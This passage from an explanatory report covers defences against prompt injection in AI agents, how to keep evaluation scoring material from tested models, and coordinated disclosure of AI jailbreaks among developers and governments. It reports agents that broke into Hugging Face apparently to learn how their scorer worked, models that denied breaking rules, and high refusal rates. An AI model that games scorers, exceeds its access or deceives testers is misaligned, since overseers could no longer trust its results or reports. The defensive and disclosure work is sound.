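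The attack text could still make the quarantined model rate a serious flaw as minor, even with every label correct. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the model's answers. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the reports that the agent rates as minor.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose a similar arrangement between parties who do not trust each other. The parties agree on a model, a fixed prompt and a list of permitted outputs. In the simplest example, two people enter their wealth and the model may answer only "first" or "second". The model must keep nothing from one use to the next. Shumailov and colleagues admit that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because the result depends on the model answering correctly. They also note that NVIDIA's H100 and H200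 chips have no mechanism to ensure that nothing remains in memory, so operators may have to switch the machine off and on between uses.

Another remedy is more precise labelling. Several of Costa's co-authors helped to develop a method that finds the parts of the context that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those parts alone and bases its label on them. The confirmation to the red team might then depend only on the staff's request and so pass the check. FIDES could accommodate this method, but Costa and colleagues did not test the two together.

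### Human approval

A person can approve an action that the check has blocked, but people who see too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and is designed to reduce the number of requests by giving the planning model information about the labels and rules, so that the model can look for a plan that needs no approval.

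Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse untrusted data, which changes the data's label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. Endorsing the red team's report would be a serious mistake, because it would mark known attack text as trusted. The developer should instead have someone approve each outgoing email individually after seeing the recipient, the full text and the labels.

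Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether someone may disclose a secret usually depends on the situation. They also left open how to design approval requests so that an attacker cannot influence what the approver sees.

### What the tests measured

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. Costa and colleagues tested three agents with the model GPT-4o: an ordinary agent, one that could pass placeholders between tools but never read their contents, and FIDES. The completion rates below are averages over the four environments, calculated from the paper's results.

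| Agent | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Placeholders only | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

With the rules on, FIDES stopped the attacks, but it completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Without the rules, it was about as vulnerable as the best statistical defence in the comparison. That defence removed unneeded tools at the start of a task and let 20 attacks through. The security therefore depends on the check. The placeholders and the quarantined model mainly help the agent work within the rules.

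A stronger model reduced the loss in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed only 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when the rules were off, and 16 points more when they were on. Some failures are intentional and would remain with any model. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

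The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successful with the rules on. Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the transcripts. They did not count attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data, but an altered summary could still mislead the safeguards team.

Costa and colleagues also labeled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A real operator does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. Marking more data as untrusted would block more work, while marking less could leave gaps in protection. They also left the fixed answer formats out of the test, so the case for narrow extraction is based only on reasoning about the design.

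Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates make these systems look worse than they are, because an unprotected agent in a sensitive job would need a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted approvals as well. These are their AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
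| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

This is a fairer comparison for the triage agent, because no careful developer would let it send email unsupervised. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, which is optimistic given what the researchers themselves write about fatigue. Several of the researchers also worked on FIDES, so their test of it is not independent.

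WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites, diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text. A triage agent would have to read such text, which would make its task much harder.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

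How much extra time and computing these systems need is less clear. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES, and each question to the quarantined model adds to both. On WASP, Prudentia needed about as many steps as the ordinary agent, but it had little need to query a second model on those tasks.

### Two designs that enforce rules on the whole system

Two designs from 2026, enclawed and Parallax, put more of the enforcement outside the agent. Metere's enclawed uses labels and also has a strict mode that loads only software components with an approved signature and allows connections only to listed addresses. It can also hold chosen actions in a queue until a person approves or rejects them. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later changes to the log can be detected. The default mode mostly issues warnings, so an operator who wants enforcement has to select strict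 mode.

enclawed can also undo some of an agent's actions. This is useful for a deleted file but not for an email, because the recipient may already have read it. Its text filter looks for known patterns such as passwords and secrecy markings, and Metere acknowledges that it will miss a paraphrased secret. Metere also warns that the guard on outgoing connections does not cover every route and that an organisation handling classified material must add controls in the operating system.

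FIDES and CaMeL treat the planning model as trusted and outside data as the danger, whereas Fokou's Parallax treats the model itself as fully untrusted. The model can propose actions, but a separate process decides whether to carry them out. That process applies fixed rules first and, for harder cases, uses a classifier or another language model, which makes those decisions less predictable than a label check.

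Fokou tested this separation by skipping the model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the checking process. Parallax blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, letting about three through, and blocked no legitimate actions. Its strictest setting blocked every attack. These results can't be compared with those for FIDES, because AgentDojo measures whether an agent can finish whole tasks. Metere's 356 tests likewise check whether enclawed's parts work as designed. Fokou and Metere each tested their own system, so a developer should repeat the tests with its own tools and data before relying on either design.

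### Keeping the scorer away from the system under test

An agent can also go after secrets without any prompt injection, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's review of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that some also looked for solutions to particular tasks.

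An evaluator should treat the tested system as a party to the exchange, with its own entry in the access rules. The system may receive the current question and the tools it needs, but not the answer key, the scoring code or the scores of earlier runs. The scoring code needs as much protection as the key, because a model that can read the code may be able to get a high score without doing the task.

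The rules in FIDES would not be enough here. A model that looks for the scorer on its own initiative may have no untrusted text in its context, in which case the integrity rule would allow its actions. Parallax is a better starting point because it assumes that the model is hostile. But it also assumes that an attacker cannot run code on the machine outside the agent system, and a test of hacking skills may be measuring that ability.

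The safest arrangement is to keep the scoring material on a separate machine that the tested system cannot reach. When the system finishes, the evaluator stops it, copies its answers to the other machine and scores them there. A label or file permission on a shared machine gives weaker protection, because it fails if the system finds a flaw in that machine's software. An instruction not to look for the scoring material protects it only if the system follows the instruction.

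This separation is a problem for tasks that need feedback along the way. A model that writes software, for instance, normally runs tests and corrects its mistakes. The evaluator can provide practice tests for this and keep the scored tests on the other machine.

If a language model grades free-text answers, it should treat them as untrusted data, work without tools and return only "correct" or "incorrect". An instruction injected into an answer could then change only that answer's grade, but if the model being tested injected one into every answer, it could still get a perfect score. The evaluator can check for this by mixing in answers that it knows to be wrong and seeing how the grader marks them.

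In the running example, the model answers yes/no questions and has no tools, so it has little chance of reaching the answer key. The evaluator can still withhold the key until the end. The enclave would run the test ten times, store the answers and shut the model down. The evaluator would then upload the key, and the approved program would calculate the score.

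## Reporting a vulnerability to the developer and to others exposed

A red team with a working attack has to get it to the people who can fix the flaw without giving it to anyone who would use it. Software security has a routine for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and tells others later, on an agreed schedule. For AI systems, the steps are:

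1. Confirm that the flaw is real.
2. Cut the report down to what the recipient needs.
3. Send it through a protected channel.
4. Agree an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the details secret.
5. Verify the fix.
6. Tell others who are exposed.
7. Publish.

Reporting a flaw in an AI model follows the same order as reporting one in software, with the same rules for channels and embargoes. But confirming the flaw, verifying a fix and deciding whom to tell are harder with AI models, because an attack may work only some of the time, may also work on other companies' models, and may have no complete fix.

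### Confirming the flaw and cutting down the report

An attack on a language model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the finder has to report a success rate, whereas one demonstration is enough to prove most software bugs. If the red team in the running example gets past the safeguards in 12 of 20 attempts, its report should give both numbers. It should also give the model version, the settings and the date, because the developer may change the model or its filters at any time.

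The team should also reword the attack and try again. If it still works, blocking the original wording won't fix the problem. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class of vulnerabilities and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Software security already has separate catalogues for types of weakness and individual flaws.

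The recipient needs enough detail to repeat the attack but seldom needs the dangerous answer it produced. The red team can demonstrate the attack with a request that the model should refuse but whose answer would harm nobody. Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to possess whatever the motive, so attaching it as evidence could be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found guidance on such material in only one.

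### Finding the right channel

The same survey covers reporting systems run by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, government-backed coordinators and public incident databases. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most ask for little about the model beyond its name, but developers also need to know the version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Only three systems accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

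A reporter can also choose the wrong channel within one company. As of December 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded adversarial testing of models from its security process and directed reports of jailbreaks to a separate email address. An attack that combines a software bug with manipulation of the model could belong in either channel.

In 2025, Longpre and others proposed standard flaw reports that would reach every affected party. FLARE-AI turns the idea into a working form with six required fields and further questions that depend on earlier answers. It produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download and send privately or submit to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among their collaborators. But helping to design the form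 does not commit these companies to accepting reports through it, and in mid-2026 the public version was still an early demonstration, so for now the red team should also contact each company directly.

Sending one report to many recipients saves work but makes it easy to spread a working attack too widely. A shared service that stored the reports would also hold a valuable collection of unfixed flaws. The red team should therefore send the standard form without the attack and put the attack in a separate file, encrypted with a key it has checked with the recipient through another channel. The separate file also helps the recipient keep the attack text away from any AI agent that sorts incoming reports.

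### Permission to test

The red team has a contract with the developer but not with the rival. If it tries the attack on the rival's public model, it may breach the terms of use, and the rival could sue or close the team's accounts. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers can study these platforms only through accounts the companies control.

In 2024, Longpre and others proposed that companies promise a safe harbour to researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would not take legal action against these researchers or suspend their accounts. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged such research.

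In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting programmes for other businesses, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies can adopt it to authorise good-faith testing and protect researchers legally. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the framework is voluntary and that the US Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research several years earlier. The Justice Department's policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

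It is unclear which leading developers have adopted the framework. Anthropic (2026) closed a disclosure programme in May. The programme's HackerOne record lists a general safe harbour but leaves the field for the AI version blank. The blank field does not mean that Anthropic refused to offer it, and the successor programme may have different terms. Until the rival's position is clear, the red team should limit itself to a few harmless test requests and keep a record of them.

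### Marking who may pass the report on

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of markings that security teams put on sensitive messages. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it.

| Marking | Who the recipient may share with |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
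| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender. Under TLP:RED, the rival's security contact cannot show the attack to an engineer, so the red team must either name every engineer who will work on the fix as a recipient or choose TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

The markings are a convention, and compliance is voluntary. No software checks them, unlike the labels in a mandatory access control system, and someone who copies the attack into a new message can leave the marking off. A contract can make the markings binding on those who sign it, but a court or regulator may still be able to demand the document. The markings also have no expiry date, so the embargo needs a separate end date.

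### How long an embargo can last

For more than a decade, people who found a software flaw commonly gave the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, no longer allows an extra 30 days for users to install a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets even shorter deadlines for 2027.

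| Finder | Late 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February | 30 days from 3 January |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | No further change announced |

Under the new rules, Anthropic may give a maintainer (someone who looks after a software project) 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose it within seven days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.

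Both organisations argue that flaws stay secret for less time because AI tools lead several people to the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, have also seen independent researchers rediscover flaws that AI tools had found, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

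Embargoes can also fail. In May 2026, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others had found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready. The 20 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that two of the security firm Calif's embargoes leaked in October and November. Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes the same afternoon as the second leak, which concerned Java.

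Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that strict deadlines would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that overloaded maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

Sinha and colleagues argue that unpatchable AI flaws may need longer timelines and coordination among more parties, which seems to conflict with the trend in software. One way to satisfy both arguments is to set separate deadlines for the warning and the attack text. The warning can follow the short software deadlines, because users need it whether or not a fix exists. The attack text can stay private longer if publishing it would mainly help attackers.

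### When AI finds the flaws

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations restricted access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. At first, Anthropic required participants to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says the company later let them share findings responsibly, after critics objected that the rule could leave smaller organisations exposed.

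Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
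| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and about 12% of the reports had led to a known patch. Many confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. That backlog is sensitive because anyone who stole it would have a list of exploitable flaws.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck disputes this account. He counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Those fixes are about 4% of the reports sent, which is a fairer comparison than about 0.6% of all candidates. The reason for the gap between 217 and 629 is unclear. VulnCheck sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but Garrity worked from Anthropic's own data.

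The work of handling these reports falls on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low-severity. An earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings do harm because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

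According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May some maintainers had asked for slower reporting. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's policy now calls for agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

Other programmes show a similar gap between the number of bugs found and the number fixed. In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases and 466 merged fixes. OpenAI's October scan of Linux produced 2,300 candidates and reproduced 1,700 of them, according to the 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind, so a finder with a large backlog cannot assume that nobody else knows about the flaws in it.

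### Fixing a flaw and checking the fix

Flaws in the software around a model can have quick fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

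CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the two flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the chain worked about half the time. A 50% success rate offers little protection, because an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. SecurityWeek reports a similar case from 2026, in which OpenAI fixed a flaw on 8 June, four days after the security firm Zenity disclosed it.

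Safeguards against misuse took longer to improve. From May to August 2025, the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. It had access to prototypes, helpful-only models and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again.

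AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many warnings while developing one. That is a substantial improvement, but some attacks may have remained. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

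A tester can show that a software fix closes a particular hole, but can only estimate how often an attack on a model still works after a repair. If the red team repeats its attack 100 times on the repaired model without success, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failed attempts.

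Tests of a fix should include new variations of the attack, since the developer may have trained the model only on the wording in the report. They should also include harmless requests on the same subject, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the other tests. Later training can bring a flaw back, so the developer should keep the attack as a private test and run it on every new version.

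### Who learns what in the running example

The red team should expect its attack to work on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A team that hijacks a robust model should therefore test the same attack on weaker models first.

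The red team's contract with the developer needs to allow the team to warn other companies exposed to the vulnerability. If a rival is exposed, it and the developer should get separate reports, because the rival does not need to know who commissioned the test or that an unreleased model exists.

The parties could follow this schedule in 2027.

| Date | Recipient | What the recipient learns | Marking |
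|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Developer's safeguards team | Full attack, success rate, and that a rival's model is affected | AMBER+STRICT |
| 12 January | Named engineers at the rival | Full attack and its success rate on their model | RED |
| 15 January | Outside coordinator, if the rival has not replied | Product and type of flaw, without the attack | AMBER+STRICT |
| 19 January | Operators of the rival's model | That a flaw exists, which features to restrict, and when to expect a fix | AMBER+STRICT |
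| 26 January | Red team | The rival's first fix, for retesting | RED |
| 11 February | Public | Type of flaw, products affected, and success rates before and after the fix | CLEAR |
| 15 March | Vetted researchers | Attack text, if the fixes have held | RED |

The deadline for a public report is 30 days after the rival receives the attack, in line with Anthropic's new rule for serious flaws. The coordinator gets involved if the rival hasn't replied after three days, rather than Anthropic's 15, because the rival's model is already in public use. If the companies have a standing channel for sharing such findings, the red team can use it to report the attack to the rival.

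The hardest timing decision is when to notify operators. They can protect themselves before a fix arrives, for example by stopping an agent from sending email or by requiring a person to approve payments. But there may be hundreds of them, and each one who receives the full attack could leak it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200.

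An early notice without the attack text gives operators most of the benefit at much less risk. Google's Project Zero adopted a similar practice in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the company, the product and the relevant dates, but no technical details (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). The notice in the running example goes only to operators because naming the features they must restrict could hint at how the attack works. Some operators will not act without proof, so the red team can offer to test their products itself instead of sending them the attack.

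There is no longer a reason to wait if the attack becomes public or someone starts using it. Operators should then get a warning the same day, with enough detail to recognise the attack in their logs, even if the rival has no fix.

The red team may also want proof of when it found the flaw. Anthropic's ledger lists a hash of each finding before disclosure, so that readers can later check the published details against it. The red team could publish a hash of its report on 11 January. It should first add a long random string to the report, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and use the hash to confirm the guess.

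## Passing findings between rival developers and governments

Details of the red team's attack reach the rival only after someone has found the right contact, agreed on a marking and exchanged encryption keys. A standing channel settles these matters in advance. It also reduces the number of contracts needed, because six developers who each want an agreement with every other need 15 (6 × 5 / 2), while a single shared agreement covers all six. The channel can also carry information that doesn't fit into a flaw report, such as a warning that a hostile group is probing several companies' models.

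### Why companies hold back

US competition law restricts what rivals may agree on and what they may tell each other about prices, output and plans. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that a properly designed exchange of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing the text of an attack is close to the kind of exchange the agencies described. Sharing the finding that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons is harder to classify, because it also reveals a future product to a rival.

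The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle competition law is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a limited exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The FTC's chairman suspects that companies want an exemption to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked by mid-September. That makes it doubtful that competition law is the main obstacle. However, meeting with officials would not stop private parties from suing. Subscribers filed an antitrust class action on 20 September,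 eight days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers have added it to the annual defence bill. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough.

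A report of a flaw can also reveal trade secrets, such as how a safeguard works. A company can lose legal protection for a secret if it shares it without confidentiality terms, which a contract can supply.

A warning from a rival also creates a record, which may later show a court that a developer knew of a danger when it released a model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Elon Musk said the liability would be "enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing between rivals may be unstable, because the first company to agree to it takes on this record. Companies therefore have an incentive to avoid warnings, but a company that does so is also more likely to release a dangerous model.

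Information given to a government can lead to action against the company that supplied it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then lifted them by the end of the month. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on an earlier model's hacking abilities in April. Nothing shows that the briefing led to the controls, but other developers may become more cautious about sharing information. In November, California sued OpenAI and cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

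For ordinary cyber threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these risks. It protects companies that share threat indicators from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and exempts what they tell the federal government from public records requests. Its definition of an indicator centres on attacks on computer systems, so it is unclear whether it covers an attack that makes a model explain how to grow a virus. The Act expires on 11 December 2026. The House has voted to extend it to 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its version of the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

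### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers fund. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six are party to an agreement on sharing information that the Forum announced in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
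- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary. A member that discovers a serious jailbreak may tell the others but does not have to.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* states that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped improve their models' safety and security. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The update doesn't give the number of reports, any times, or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it.

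The agreement leaves out xAI, every Chinese developer and all outside evaluators. In February, the Forum planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other leading developers, but has not announced a result. In the running example, the developer could pass the red team's attack to the rival through the Forum if both are members. The red team could not do so itself. The operators of the rival's model would still need a separate warning.

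### A clearing house for software flaws

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI version in July 2025, but there appears to be no public evidence that one was operating by late 2026. In June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in recommending them.

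In July 2026, the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house through which AI developers and operators of essential services share reports of software flaws found by AI. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA manage it. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes them on through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. This could reduce the duplicate reports that overload volunteer maintainers.

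The White House has not named the developers involved, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, and questions about liability and confidentiality remain open. Gold Eagle is meant for flaws that AI finds in other software. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI itself, so the red team's attack does not clearly fall within its scope.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

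In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. They used ordinary API connections, with some outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3.

According to Mint, the tests found that Anthropic's Claude models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's models were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A developer can miss such weaknesses if it uses only its own tests, because it may have trained its models with those tests in mind.

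OpenAI said at the time that its next model, GPT-5, had improved on several of the weaknesses. But OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out and had its own reasons to fix those weaknesses, so the improvement is not evidence that the exchange worked.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers on a legally binding version of their arrangement to test each other's models. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, relaying a September report by The Information, says each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

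A promise not to keep data would protect both sides. A tester could not save the model's answers to train its own model, and the host could not save the test questions. But a tester needs some transcripts to prove a finding and to check a fix later, so the contract would need an exception for failed tests. It would also need a way to check that both sides deleted the rest.

Excluding unreleased models is a more serious limit. About 95% of the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so tests of commercial models would have missed that model.

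There is no public evidence that the companies signed the agreement. A person familiar with the talks told The Information it was unclear whether the deal had been concluded before the July break-in, and both companies declined to comment. Several outlets, including Mint, described the talks as still under way in September. Ehsan, citing a podcast, writes that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The podcast is weak evidence, but The Information's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, also suggests the talks had ended without a clear result.

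### Agreements with the US government

A government institute can test models from rival developers without competing with them. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI also tests models after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Lau and Frame (2026) explain in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new agreements expand on those OpenAI and Anthropic have had since 2024.

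These agreements are voluntary. An executive order in June added another voluntary review, in which developers submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Thirty days is about 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for even the shallowest access.

Like other evaluators, CAISI needs model versions with reduced safeguards, and a government is better able than most to keep them secure. But CAISI may have trouble using what it receives. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of large technology companies.

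The count of 40 measures how active CAISI is, but not how many evaluations led a developer to change something. In the best public example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI could also be useful as a hub, warning one developer about a weakness it had found in another's model. No public account describes it doing so privately, and it would presumably need permission from the developer whose model had the weakness.

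### Testing against classified knowledge

Governments hold some information that they cannot share with a developer under any contract. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. An official who confirms that a model's answer about a warhead is correct may therefore be revealing classified information.

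Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working on this problem in 2024. Anthropic made a version of Claude available in a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA staff with security clearances could question it and judge the answers. The questions and answers stayed in that environment, and Anthropic needed only the conclusions. In effect, the transcript was labelled classified, and only the government could declassify part of it.

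Anthropic also wanted a filter that could recognise dangerous nuclear conversations, so its engineers needed some of the government's knowledge. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish work on weapons from ordinary questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list general enough for people without clearances to read. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts.

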